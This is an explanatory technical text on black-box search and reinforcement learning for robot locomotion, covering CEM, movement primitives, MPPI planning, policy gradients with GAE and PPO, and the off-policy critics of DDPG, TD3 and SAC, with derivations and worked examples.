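The cross-entropy method (CEM) is simpler than CMA-ES. It draws candidates from a Gaussian, keeps the best few, called the elites, and uses their mean and covariance for the next Gaussian. It differs from CMA-ES mainly in measuring the elites' spread around their own mean rather than the previous Gaussian's mean.

This can make CEM stop too soon. Suppose the return rises steadily in one direction, the search starts with a variance of 1 in that direction, and the elites are the best third of a very large sample. Their mean lies 1.09 beyond the old mean. Their variance around their own mean is 0.28, so CEM narrows its search. The CMA-ES estimate uses the average squared step from the old mean, which is 1.47, so it widens the search. If CEM kept narrowing at this rate, it could travel only about 2.3 of its initial standard deviations in total, even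 on an endless slope. Lee describes the usual remedy, a floor on the variance, but too high a floor would keep the samples needlessly scattered.

### Movement primitives

Another way to make covariance adaptation affordable is to search over far fewer numbers. A movement primitive describes a whole movement with a short formula. For a steady gait, the target angle of joint j could be

q_j(φ) = Σ_k w_jk b_k(φ)

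where φ is the phase of the stride, from 0 to 1. Each b_k is a fixed bump centred on a different point in the stride, and the weight w_jk determines how far that bump moves the joint. If each leg has six joints, each joint uses five bumps, and the right leg repeats the left leg's motion half a stride later, the gait has only 30 parameters. The covariance matrix then has 900 entries. For a single movement such as a reach, a common version adds a fading sum of bumps to a simulated spring that pulls the joint towards its goal.

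The same parameters shape the movement from start to finish, so one score per rollout is enough to compare candidates. The score can be the height of a jump or how far a thrown ball lands from its target, even though neither belongs to a single time step. With so few parameters, an engineer can also consider Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to past scores to reduce the number of trials needed.

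A primitive like this plays back the same movement whatever happens. After a push, a PD controller pulls the joints back towards their targets, but the robot will not take an extra step to catch itself unless something else adds feedback. The bumps also limit which movements the search can find. Five wide bumps may describe a smooth leg swing well, but they cannot produce a sudden correction.

### Searching for actions while the robot moves

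Black-box search can also choose motor commands directly, without training a policy. The parameters are then the commands for the next fraction of a second. This is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner repeatedly does the following:

1. Estimate the robot's current state.
2. Simulate many possible command sequences from that state and add up their rewards.
3. Combine the results into an improved plan.
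4. Send the first command to the robot, shift the rest of the plan forward by one step, and start again.

Shifting the old plan gives the next search a good starting point, so the planner may need only one round of sampling per control step.

A half-second plan for 12 joints at 50 commands a second contains 300 numbers. Planners often reduce this number by choosing the commands at a few moments and drawing a smooth curve, or spline, between them. Five moments require only 60 numbers. The smoothing also avoids jerky commands, but Lee points out that it can rule out useful fast corrections. *Sampling Strategy Design for Model Predictive Path Integral Control on Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) builds on a planner that used cubic splines to run in real time on a legged robot, and compares cubic splines with Bézier curves and straight-line interpolation.

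Predictive sampling is the simplest planner of this kind. It simulates the current plan and many randomly changed copies of it, then keeps whichever scores highest. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that predictive sampling performed competitively with more sophisticated planners in earlier experiments, but those experiments ran only in simulation and needed workstation-class computers.

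### Where the exponential weights come from

Predictive sampling keeps only the sample with the highest return. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead averages all the samples, using weights that grow exponentially with return. Lee derives these weights from a trade-off between achieving a high return and staying close to a reference distribution.

Let V be a sequence of commands and R(V) its simulated return. Let p be a Gaussian distribution centred on the current plan U. The aim is to find a distribution q over sequences that maximises

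E_q[R(V)] − λ E_q[log(q(V)/p(V))]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p. It measures how much q differs from p, and it is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The number λ, the temperature, sets the price of moving away from p. Putting both terms inside one logarithm gives

−λ E_q[ log( q(V) / (p(V) exp(R(V)/λ)) ) ]

Now define q*(V) = p(V) exp(R(V)/λ)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective becomes

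−λ × (KL divergence from q to q*) + λ log Z

Since Z does not depend on q, the maximum occurs when the divergence is zero, so q* is the best distribution.

The robot needs a single plan, so MPPI looks for the Gaussian of fixed width that best matches q*. Lee shows that the centre of this Gaussian is the average of V under q*. The planner can't usually draw samples from q* directly, but it can draw them from p and weight each one by q*/p, which is proportional to exp(R/λ). For K samples Vⱼ = U + εⱼ with returns Rⱼ, this gives

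wⱼ = exp(Rⱼ/λ) / Σₗ exp(Rₗ/λ)

U ← U + Σⱼ wⱼεⱼ

Lee's own version centres the reference distribution on zero commands. This adds a correction to each sample's score and acts like a quadratic penalty on effort.

Take three half-second plans for the walking robot. The first walks perfectly and earns 1.2 points on each of its 25 steps, or 30 in total. The others earn 29 and 25. Their weights depend strongly on the temperature:

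| Temperature λ | Weight of the plan earning 30 | Weight of the plan earning 29 | Weight of the plan earning 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.242 |

MPPI nearly copies the best sampled plan at a low temperature, much as predictive sampling does, but averages good and mediocre plans almost equally at a high temperature.

Averaging can also fail when the good plans are very different. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit it. Lee recommends simulating the averaged plan before using it, and having a checked plan or backup controller ready in case it fails.

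### A comparison on six tasks

Jordana and colleagues compared these methods on six simulated planning tasks: balancing one pole on a cart, balancing a double pole, pushing a T-shaped block, keeping a humanoid balanced, getting a humanoid to stand up, and making a four-legged robot walk. Every method used 2,048 samples per iteration, and the results are averages over six seeds.

On two difficult tasks, making a quadruped walk and a humanoid stand up, MPPI did better than a plain smoothed gradient like the one behind ES. The smoothed gradient diverged, even with very small steps, unless the experimenters removed rollouts with extremely high costs. One such rollout can produce a huge gradient estimate, whereas MPPI gives it almost no weight.

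MPPI still needed a different step size for each task. Moving the mean a tenth of the way to the new average worked better for the quadruped, but moving it all the way worked better for the humanoid. With covariance adaptation added to MPPI, one pair of settings worked well on several tasks. The best combination moved the mean all the way at each iteration and the covariance a tenth of the way.

Adapting the covariance takes less computation if the planner omits correlations between time steps. For 25 steps and 12 joints, a full matrix has 90,000 entries, while 25 blocks of 12 by 12 have 3,600. Jordana and colleagues found that the separate blocks worked about as well as the full matrix. This probably makes covariance adaptation practical for much longer plans.

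Overall, CEM and the version of MPPI with covariance adaptation performed best. CEM tended to find better final plans, and both versions of MPPI to improve faster in the first few iterations. Fast early improvement may matter more on a moving robot, which has time for only a few iterations. But the benchmark measures progress per iteration, so it does not show which planner would control a physical robot best within a fixed computing time.

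### What replanning makes possible and what limits it

The main advantage of planning at run time is that a new reward takes effect without retraining. If an engineer lowers the walking robot's target speed from 1 to 0.5 metres per second, the planner uses the new target the next time it scores its samples. An ordinary policy has to be retrained unless it takes the target speed as an input. Replanning therefore makes it quick to try out reward weights, including ones written by a language model. Finding a good reward can still take many attempts, but each is much shorter.

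Computing time is the main limit. A planner that produces 50 plans a second has 20 milliseconds for each one. If each plan uses 2,048 half-second rollouts, at 1,000 physics steps per simulated second, the simulator must compute about a million steps in those 20 milliseconds, or 51 million a second. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* describes an earlier system for a 12-joint quadruped that simulated 10,000 rollouts of 12 steps each in under 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor, although its designers had fixed the gait frequency in advance. Another system ran MPPI on joint commands 100 times a second.

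Lee concludes that searching fewer dimensions and shortening the delay can matter more than drawing many samples. Lee's example is a planner by Alvarez and colleagues that controlled a Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped, using simulations on an ordinary multicore processor. The planner searched over a small number of joint targets and followed a reference gait.

If planning takes too long, the robot has to carry out several commands before it gets a new plan. Jordana and colleagues warn that this can make the robot unstable, and recommend replanning at least 50 times a second for dynamic tasks. Stopping the search early leaves a less precise plan, which can cause vibrations or failures.

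Planners often look only a short way ahead to save time, which can hide the consequences of a bad movement. Suppose the walking robot can reach its target speed immediately by pitching forward, but will fall after 0.8 seconds. A half-second plan includes the speed reward but not the fall. The survival bonus does not help, because if the robot stays upright for the half second in every sampled plan, each plan gets the same 12.5 points, which cancel out of the MPPI weights. The reward therefore needs a term that drops before the robot falls, such as a penalty on body tilt, or the planner needs to add a learned estimate of the return beyond the end of the plan.

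Hard constraints are also difficult to handle. Giving zero weight to every sample that violates a constraint is stricter than adding a penalty, but the average of the remaining samples can still violate it, and sometimes no samples remain. Equality constraints, such as keeping a hand at one precise height, are even harder to handle because random samples almost never satisfy them. Jordana and colleagues knew of no successful demonstration of sampling-based MPC with hard constraints on a complex robot.

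These methods also depend on the simulator. Lee stresses that more samples cannot correct a biased model, and an optimiser may even select actions that exploit the model's errors. Replanning from fresh measurements can correct some of the resulting drift, but only after the robot has started to move the wrong way.

Jordana and colleagues judge that planners of this kind have not yet matched the best RL results on physical robots. A trained policy only has to evaluate its network at each step, because the search happened beforehand. Engineers can also combine the two approaches, either by planning good movements offline and training a policy on them, or by using a trained policy to suggest where a planner should search. *RGB* (2026) does the latter for whole-body control of a humanoid, using a learned policy to guide the samples that MPPI draws.

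## Reinforcement learning from the reward at each step

Reinforcement learning needs a policy that can take different actions in the same state, so that it can work out which actions led to better rewards. For a walking robot, the network usually outputs a mean target angle μ(s) for each joint, and the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Below, π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s.

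### Deriving the policy gradient

The derivation uses the same trick as the ES gradient, but applies it to rollouts. Let P(τ; θ) be the probability of a rollout τ and R(τ) its return. Then J(θ) is the integral of R(τ)P(τ; θ) over all rollouts. Only P depends on θ, and the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of log P, so

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) ]

P is a product of the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the probability of the action and of the state that follows it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

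log P(τ; θ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The starting state and the physics do not depend on θ, so their terms disappear when we differentiate. This leaves the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This formula requires differentiating only the policy network, not the foot contacts or reward thresholds. For one joint with Gaussian noise, ∇log π(a|s) equals (a − μ(s))/σ² times ∇μ(s). If the network outputs a mean μ(s) of 0.30 radians, noise changes the action a to 0.35, and σ is 0.1, then the factor multiplying ∇μ(s) is 5. A positive return moves the mean towards 0.35, and a negative return moves it away.

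### Cutting the noise in the estimate

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. It weights every action by the return of the whole rollout, including rewards the robot earned before taking that action.

The fix works because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever θ is. The average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is therefore the derivative of 1, which is zero. The average is still zero if we multiply ∇log π(a|s) by any number fixed before the robot chose the action, so we can add or remove such terms without biasing the gradient.

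This lets us drop the rewards from before step t and weight action aₜ by the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from step t onwards. We can also subtract a baseline b(sₜ), which may depend on the state but not on the action.

A one-step task shows how much a baseline can help. Suppose the policy draws an action a from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and receives a reward of 100 + a. The true derivative of the average reward with respect to the mean is 1. Without a baseline, the estimate from one sample is (100 + a)a, which has a standard deviation of about 100. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the reward changes the estimate to a², which has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Without the baseline, the same accuracy takes about 5,000 times as many samples.

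A natural baseline is V(s), the average return to come from state s under the current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The exact advantage is unknown, so the program has to estimate it, usually with a critic, a second network trained on the returns from the collected rollouts to predict V.

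### Credit in a three-step episode

Suppose an episode has only three actions and no discounting. The robot steps normally, then trips, then catches itself. The critic's predictions are correct for the current policy.

| Action | Reward | Reward-to-go | V before the action | Episode total minus average | Reward-to-go minus V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal step | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
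| Trip | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Catch | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The episode earned 2.4, compared with an average of 3.0. A method that uses only the total treats all three actions as equally bad, including the catch. It would still learn over many episodes that catching helps, because episodes with a good catch score higher on average, but it would need more episodes than a method that uses the reward at each step.

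Reward-to-go minus V correctly favours the catch, because 1.2 is a good result from a state in which the policy usually earns only 0.6. But it still blames the normal step for the trip that followed. The critic can remove this error too. After the normal step, the robot had earned 1.0 and reached a state worth 2.0, exactly the 3.0 that the critic had predicted. The temporal-difference (TD) residual makes this comparison at each step:

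δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the three actions it gives 0, −1.2 and +0.6. The trip now gets all the blame.

### A dial between bias and variance

The TD residual works well here because the critic's prediction is correct. Suppose the critic had predicted 1.8 for the state after the trip instead of the correct 0.6. The residual for the trip would be 0.2 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 0, so tripping would look harmless. More rollouts would not help as long as the critic kept making this error. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

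Reward-to-go minus V still gives the trip a score of −0.6 in this case, because it uses the rewards that actually followed. The wrong prediction lowers the catch's score from +0.6 to −0.6, but it lowers the score of every other action in that state by the same amount, so it adds noise without adding bias.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two approaches:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

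The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the first residual remains, and at λ = 1 the sum telescopes to the discounted reward-to-go minus V. With the correct critic, the example gives:

| λ | Normal step | Trip | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

GAE is closely related to potential-based reward shaping. The residual δₜ is the reward plus a shaping bonus whose potential is V. If V is exact, this bonus moves an action's delayed effects into the step when the robot takes it, and later residuals contain only noise, which the factor λ discounts. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on later residuals fade over about 17 steps, or a third of a second at 50 steps a second. With λ = 1, they fade over about 100 steps.

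Schulman and colleagues tested this on a simulated biped with 10 motors. The reward combined forward speed, penalties on torque and impact, and a constant bonus of 0.2. In results averaged over nine runs, the best values were 0.96 to 0.99 for λ and 0.99 to 0.995 for γ. With λ = 0, the bias was too large. For getting up off the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so λ doesn't always need careful tuning.

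They also updated the policy before the critic at each iteration. If the critic were updated first and fit the latest rollouts too closely, every residual would shrink to zero, and so would the policy gradient.

### One iteration of PPO

A plain policy gradient method takes one step on each batch of rollouts and then has to collect new ones. Taking many steps on the same batch would save simulation, but the data come from the old policy, and the estimate gets worse as the new policy moves away from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) allows several passes over a batch and removes the incentive to move too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe an iteration as follows:

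1. Run the current policy in N simulations for T steps each. Record the states, actions and rewards, and how likely the policy was to choose each action.
2. Compute an advantage for every step, usually with GAE. The critic's prediction for the last state stands in for the rest of the episode, so T can be much shorter than an episode.
3. Split the NT steps into small batches and take a gradient step on each. Go through the whole set K times, and train the critic as well.
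4. Discard the data and start again with the new policy.

In their main benchmark, T was 2,048, each small batch had 64 steps, and K was 10, so one simulated robot provides enough data for 320 gradient steps per iteration. With thousands of simulated robots, T can be very short. For example, 4,096 robots taking 24 steps each, about half a second of walking, produce 98,304 steps of data.

The policy's part of the objective uses the ratio ρ = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which is 1 at the start of each iteration and rises as an action becomes more likely. For one step with advantage A, the objective is

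min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip keeps the ratio between the two limits. When ρ = 1, its gradient is the usual policy gradient. With ε = 0.2, an action with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5 counts as 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 and not as 3.0. Making this action even more likely gains nothing, so its gradient is zero.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Counts as | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
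| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Makes the action more likely |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Makes the action less likely |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

Because of the minimum, the rule does not encourage further movement in the direction that the advantage favours, but it still corrects a policy that has moved the wrong way.

Limiting the ratio to 1.2 allows only small changes to the mean action. If σ is 0.1 radian and the noise pushed one joint 0.1 radian above its mean, moving the mean about 0.02 radian towards that action raises the ratio to 1.2. With 12 such joints, the ratios multiply, so moving each mean about 0.0015 radian is enough. Gradients from other steps can still push the ratio past 1.2, so clipping does not strictly enforce the limit.

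Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated tasks with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1:

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best fixed penalty on the policy's change | 0.72 |
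| Best adaptive penalty on the policy's change | 0.74 |

The score without clipping is negative because one task went extremely badly. Some limit on how much the policy changes is clearly necessary. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker, because the differences are small and the same 21 runs were used both to choose the settings and to compare them.

### Learning from stored steps

PPO is on-policy, so it throws away its data after each iteration. Off-policy methods keep each step in a replay buffer as a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, action, reward and next state. An old record stays useful because the reward and next state depend on the state and action, not on which policy chose the action.

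The critic in these methods usually predicts Q(s, a). It learns from the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it. For each stored step, the program computes a target

y = r + γQ′(s′, π(s′))

and adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to y. The action in s′ comes from a recent policy, even if the record is old. If the robot fell, nothing follows and the target is just r.

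For example, the walking robot receives a reward of 1.2 per step, so with γ = 0.99 and no time limit the correct Q is 120. If the critic predicts 100 everywhere, the target is 1.2 + 99 = 100.2. Each full round of updates closes only 1% of the gap, so halving it takes about 69 rounds. Off-policy methods therefore often need many critic updates, and errors in one prediction can spread to others in the same way.

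Q′ is the target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. Without it, every update would also shift the target the critic is trained to match. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, moved the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update. On a simulated hopping robot, they found that the critic converged at every copying speed they tried when the policy was fixed, but that fast copying made its predictions diverge when the policy was being trained too.

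The policy in these methods is also called the actor. A deterministic actor can improve by following the slope of the critic:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) ∇π(s) ], with a = π(s)

In the deterministic policy gradient, if the critic predicts a higher return for a slightly larger knee angle, the update changes the actor's weights so that it outputs a larger knee angle. The physics has no usable derivative, but the critic is a neural network, so the program can differentiate that instead. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) combines this update with a replay buffer and target networks. It explores by adding noise to the actor's output while it collects data.

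### Why critics overestimate

The highest of several noisy predictions is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 100, and the critic's error for each is independently +10 or −10 with equal probability. The higher prediction is 110 three times out of four and 90 otherwise, so it averages 105, even though each prediction on its own averages 100.

The Bellman target then propagates the error to earlier states. When γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 in the target at every step raises the predicted return by 10.

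DDPG never takes an explicit maximum, but its actor climbs the critic and so has a similar effect. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this by comparing a small update along the learned critic's slope with an equally small update along the slope of the true Q. Call the resulting policies "actual" and "ideal". Then

critic's value of actual ≥ critic's value of ideal ≥ true value of ideal ≥ true value of actual

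The outer inequalities hold because each update is the best small step for increasing the function it is based on. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate the ideal policy's value on average. Together they imply that the critic overestimates the value of the policy the robot will use.

The actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates as well as towards good ones, and the next Bellman targets use the overrated actions. Trying such an action on the robot can correct the critic, but by then the actor may be moving towards another error. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "downward spiral", which can be especially severe when a policy moves from simulation to hardware. The paper also notes that more critic updates per step of data make better use of the data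 but can amplify the critic's errors.

The bias is easy to find in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on a simulated hopper and a two-legged walker and compared the critic's average prediction with the returns the policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were clearly too high on both robots.

### TD3's two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues' own algorithm, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), makes three changes to DDPG.

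- It trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target. If they predict 130 and 118 for the next state and action, the target uses 118. The critics start from different random weights, so they are less likely to overrate the same action.
- It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its error first.
- It adds a little random noise to the next action when it computes the target. A narrow peak in the critic then counts for less, because nearby actions don't share it.

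The lower of two predictions can be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error because the actor tends to avoid underrated actions, so the error spreads less. They removed each change in turn and measured the average return over ten runs of a million steps:

| Version | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Two-legged walker | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
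| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the lower of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Using the lower of two critics' estimates matters most, particularly for the ant, but it didn't help the half-cheetah. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because full TD3's best returns on the ant had a standard deviation of about 1,000 across runs.

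Later researchers have questioned whether taking the minimum is always worth the underestimation it causes. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) builds on TD3 and tries to correct this underestimation. Seo and colleagues got better humanoid walking by averaging the two critics' estimates instead. They also used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and cite earlier evidence that taking the minimum is harmful when combined with it. How pessimistic the estimates should be probably depends on how large the critics' errors are to begin with.

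### SAC's entropy bonus

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses a replay buffer and two critics, but its policy stays random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's actions are. The objective becomes

E[ Σ ( rₜ + α × entropy of π in state sₜ ) ]

where the temperature α sets the price of randomness. For Gaussian noise, doubling σ raises the entropy by 0.69 per joint. With 12 joints and α = 0.01, this is worth 0.083 per step, compared with a reward of 1.2 for good walking. The robot therefore keeps exploring where precision matters little, and reduces its noise where a wrong movement would cost more than the bonus. The bonus also means that the best policy under SAC's objective can differ from the best one under the written reward.

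The critic's target includes the bonus:

y = r + γ[ min(Q₁′, Q₂′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Here the policy samples an action a′ in state s′, and both critics evaluate it. A less likely action has a lower log π, so it gets a larger bonus.

SAC's actor update has the same mathematical form as MPPI, the planner from the previous section. The ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), and SAC moves the actor towards the closest distribution its network can represent. To compute the gradient, SAC writes the action as a function of the network's output and a separate random number ε, for example μ + σε, and differentiates the critic through this function. The random actions cover a small region around μ, so a narrow error in the critic has less effect, much as with TD3's noisy targets.

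A fixed α is hard to choose because multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the bonus a tenth as important, and typical rewards also grow as the robot learns to walk. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore set a target for the average entropy and adjust α automatically, raising it when the policy is too predictable and lowering it when the policy is too random. This largely removed the need to tune α for each task.

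Seo and colleagues also found that automatic tuning of α consistently beat fixed values. But a large initial α combined with a high limit on σ sometimes made training unstable, so they started α at 0.001 and capped σ at 1. Their version of SAC slightly outperformed their version of TD3 in several walking set-ups. They suspect that better exploration explains this, but did not test it separately.

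### Extra rollouts from a learned model

A program can learn more from stored steps by training another network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then starts from a stored state, runs the current policy in this learned dynamics model for a few steps, and trains the critic on the predicted steps as well as the stored ones.

These extra rollouts usually have to be short because prediction errors build up. If an error grows by 10% per step, it is 1.6 times as large after 5 steps but 117 times as large after 50. An actor trained in the model can also exploit the model's mistakes, much as it exploits the critic's.

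### Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

Jordana and colleagues show that the policy gradient and the ES gradient are closely related. Write each random action as a = μ(s) + σε. If σ is fixed and we leave out discounting, the two gradients are

ES: (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ]

Policy gradient: (1/σ) E[ Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) εₜ ∇μ(sₜ) ]

Evolution strategies (ES) and the policy gradient both multiply random noise by a score and average the results. ES smooths the return over nearby networks, while a stochastic policy smooths it over nearby actions. The policy gradient therefore has an extra factor, ∇μ, which converts a change in the action into a change in the weights.

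The best policy under heavy exploration noise may therefore perform poorly once the noise is removed, as with a large σ in ES. Engineers often train a random policy and then remove the noise by running only the policy's mean on the robot. For instance, a robot that learned to walk with noisy joints may take wider steps than it needs without the noise.

Jordana and colleagues used the connection to modify DDPG and TD3. Both normally differentiate the critic to find how the action should change. The modified versions sampled 10 random changes to the action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and estimated the slope from the critic's predictions. One version used the same formula as a smoothed ES gradient, and another used exponential weights like MPPI's. The extra samples needed no simulation, because only the critic had to evaluate them.

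Jordana and colleagues ran each version five times on seven simulated tasks. Both kinds of smoothing improved DDPG significantly, but the results for TD3 were unclear. They suggest that TD3 was already so strong on these tasks that it had little room to improve. They also changed only the actor's update and did not retune the rest. Another plausible reason is that TD3 already smooths the critic through the noise in its targets, so a second round of smoothing had fewer narrow peaks to remove.

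## Choosing an optimiser: samples, computing time and repeatability

Training a policy with an optimiser takes experience, computation and waiting time. Experience is the number of steps the robot takes during training, in simulation or in the world. Computation is the processor time used to simulate those steps and update the networks. Waiting time is how long the engineer waits for a usable policy.

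A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. When Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy (ES) to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, training took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The waiting time fell by a factor of 66, but the computation rose from about 200 to 240 core-hours. On Atari games, ES used 1 billion frames per game and an RL method called A3C used 320 million, but both needed about the same amount of neural network computation. ES has no critic to train and does not compute gradients through the network, which cuts the computation per episode by about two thirds.

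Optimisers are hard to compare on waiting time because the result depends on when training stops. *GR2PO* (2026) introduces an RL algorithm that finished a fixed number of simulated steps sooner than proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on two of three robots, but PPO improved faster early in training on some tasks. An engineer who stops at the first good policy may therefore prefer the method that takes longer to complete all the steps.

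Training time also depends on the software. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation on a workstation's CPU while its GPU updated the networks. This made training 3 to 10 times faster than existing software on the same workstation, mainly for methods that learn from stored data. PPO gained little, taking about 109 minutes instead of 111 to 121, because it must wait for fresh rollouts before each update.

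### Why long episodes favour ES over a simple policy gradient

Salimans and colleagues compare ES with the simplest policy gradient, which weights every action by the return of the whole rollout. The variances of the two gradient estimates are roughly

Policy gradient: Var(return) × Var( Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) )

ES: Var(return) × Var( ∇log p(z; θ) )

where p is the bell curve from which ES draws its perturbed parameters z. The sum in the first line has one term per step, and the terms are uncorrelated, so its variance grows in proportion to the length of the episode. ES draws its noise once per episode, so its second factor stays the same however long the episode lasts.

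Take a policy with a single parameter, a constant offset to the knee's target angle. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radian and that returns vary by about 300 points, mostly for unrelated reasons. The typical error of a gradient estimate from one rollout, in points per radian, is then:

| Steps in the episode | Simple policy gradient | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
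| 1,000 | 95,000 | 3,000 |

At 1,000 steps, the policy gradient needs about 1,000 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

This assumes that both methods can use noise of the same size. An ES perturbation shifts the knee in the same direction for the whole episode, whereas independent noise at each step partly cancels out, so the robot may tolerate less noise from ES. If ES had to make its perturbations 32 times smaller to keep the robot upright, its error would also grow to 95,000.

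### Why large networks favour noise in the actions

The main weakness of ES, which the one-parameter example doesn't show, is having only one score per rollout to estimate the effects of many random numbers. ES draws one random number per weight, so a network with 50,000 weights needs 50,000 per rollout. A policy gradient randomises the motor targets at each step instead, so a robot with 12 motor targets and 1,000 steps needs 12,000. For a linear policy with 2,700 entries, ES needs only 2,700, fewer than the policy gradient.

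The parameter count that matters for ES is the effective one, which can be much smaller than the number of weights but is unknown before training.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, worked out how the two difficulties scale. They derived upper bounds on the number of samples that each kind of search needs to bring the average squared gradient below ε. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

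Noise in the parameters: d²/ε³

Noise in the actions: p²H⁴/ε⁴

where d is the number of policy parameters, p the number of action dimensions and H the number of steps. If we also ignore ε, the bounds are equal when H = √(d/p), which is about 65 steps for 50,000 weights and 12 joints.

That crossover is not a usable rule, because upper bounds can be far above what a method needs in practice and the constants they omit may differ greatly. But Vemula and colleagues' experiments agreed with the direction of the theory. On an image-recognition task with one decision per episode, noise in the actions worked better for a large network. On simulated robots, noise in the parameters did better as episodes got longer.

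### How critics and discounting change the comparison

Current RL methods for robots rarely use the simple estimate. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a GAE parameter λ of 0.95, the weights on later rewards fade over about 17 steps. Each reward mostly affects the credit for the last 17 × 12 = 204 or so random numbers, instead of every earlier one in the episode. This removes much of the disadvantage of long episodes.

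Relying on a critic introduces bias. If an action's main effect comes three seconds later, or 150 steps at 50 steps a second, the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic to predict that effect. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES when actions have long-lasting effects, the effective number of steps is large and no good critic is available. These conditions mostly don't hold for ordinary walking, because a badly placed foot usually causes trouble within a second and a critic can learn to recognise a robot that is about to fall.

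RL can also learn more from each rollout by training on it repeatedly, while standard ES uses it for a single update. But ES doesn't need retuning when the control rate changes. Doubling the rate from 50 to 100 commands a second doubles the number of actions in a 20-second walk, and it halves RL's time horizon in seconds if γ stays at 0.99.

### Early comparisons on simulated robots

The cleanest early comparison of the two approaches is in *Policy Improvement* (2012). Stulp and Sigaud started from PI², an RL algorithm that averages trial movements and gives better ones more weight, much as MPPI does. They turned it into a black-box method, PIBB, with two modifications, leaving the rest unchanged. PIBB performed as well as PI² or better on several tasks.

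The result shows that using the reward at each step does not always help. It is probably also partly due to the small search spaces common in robot learning at the time. A movement primitive may have only 30 parameters, and the main weakness of black-box search is handling large numbers of them. Stulp and Sigaud expected the better approach to depend on the task.

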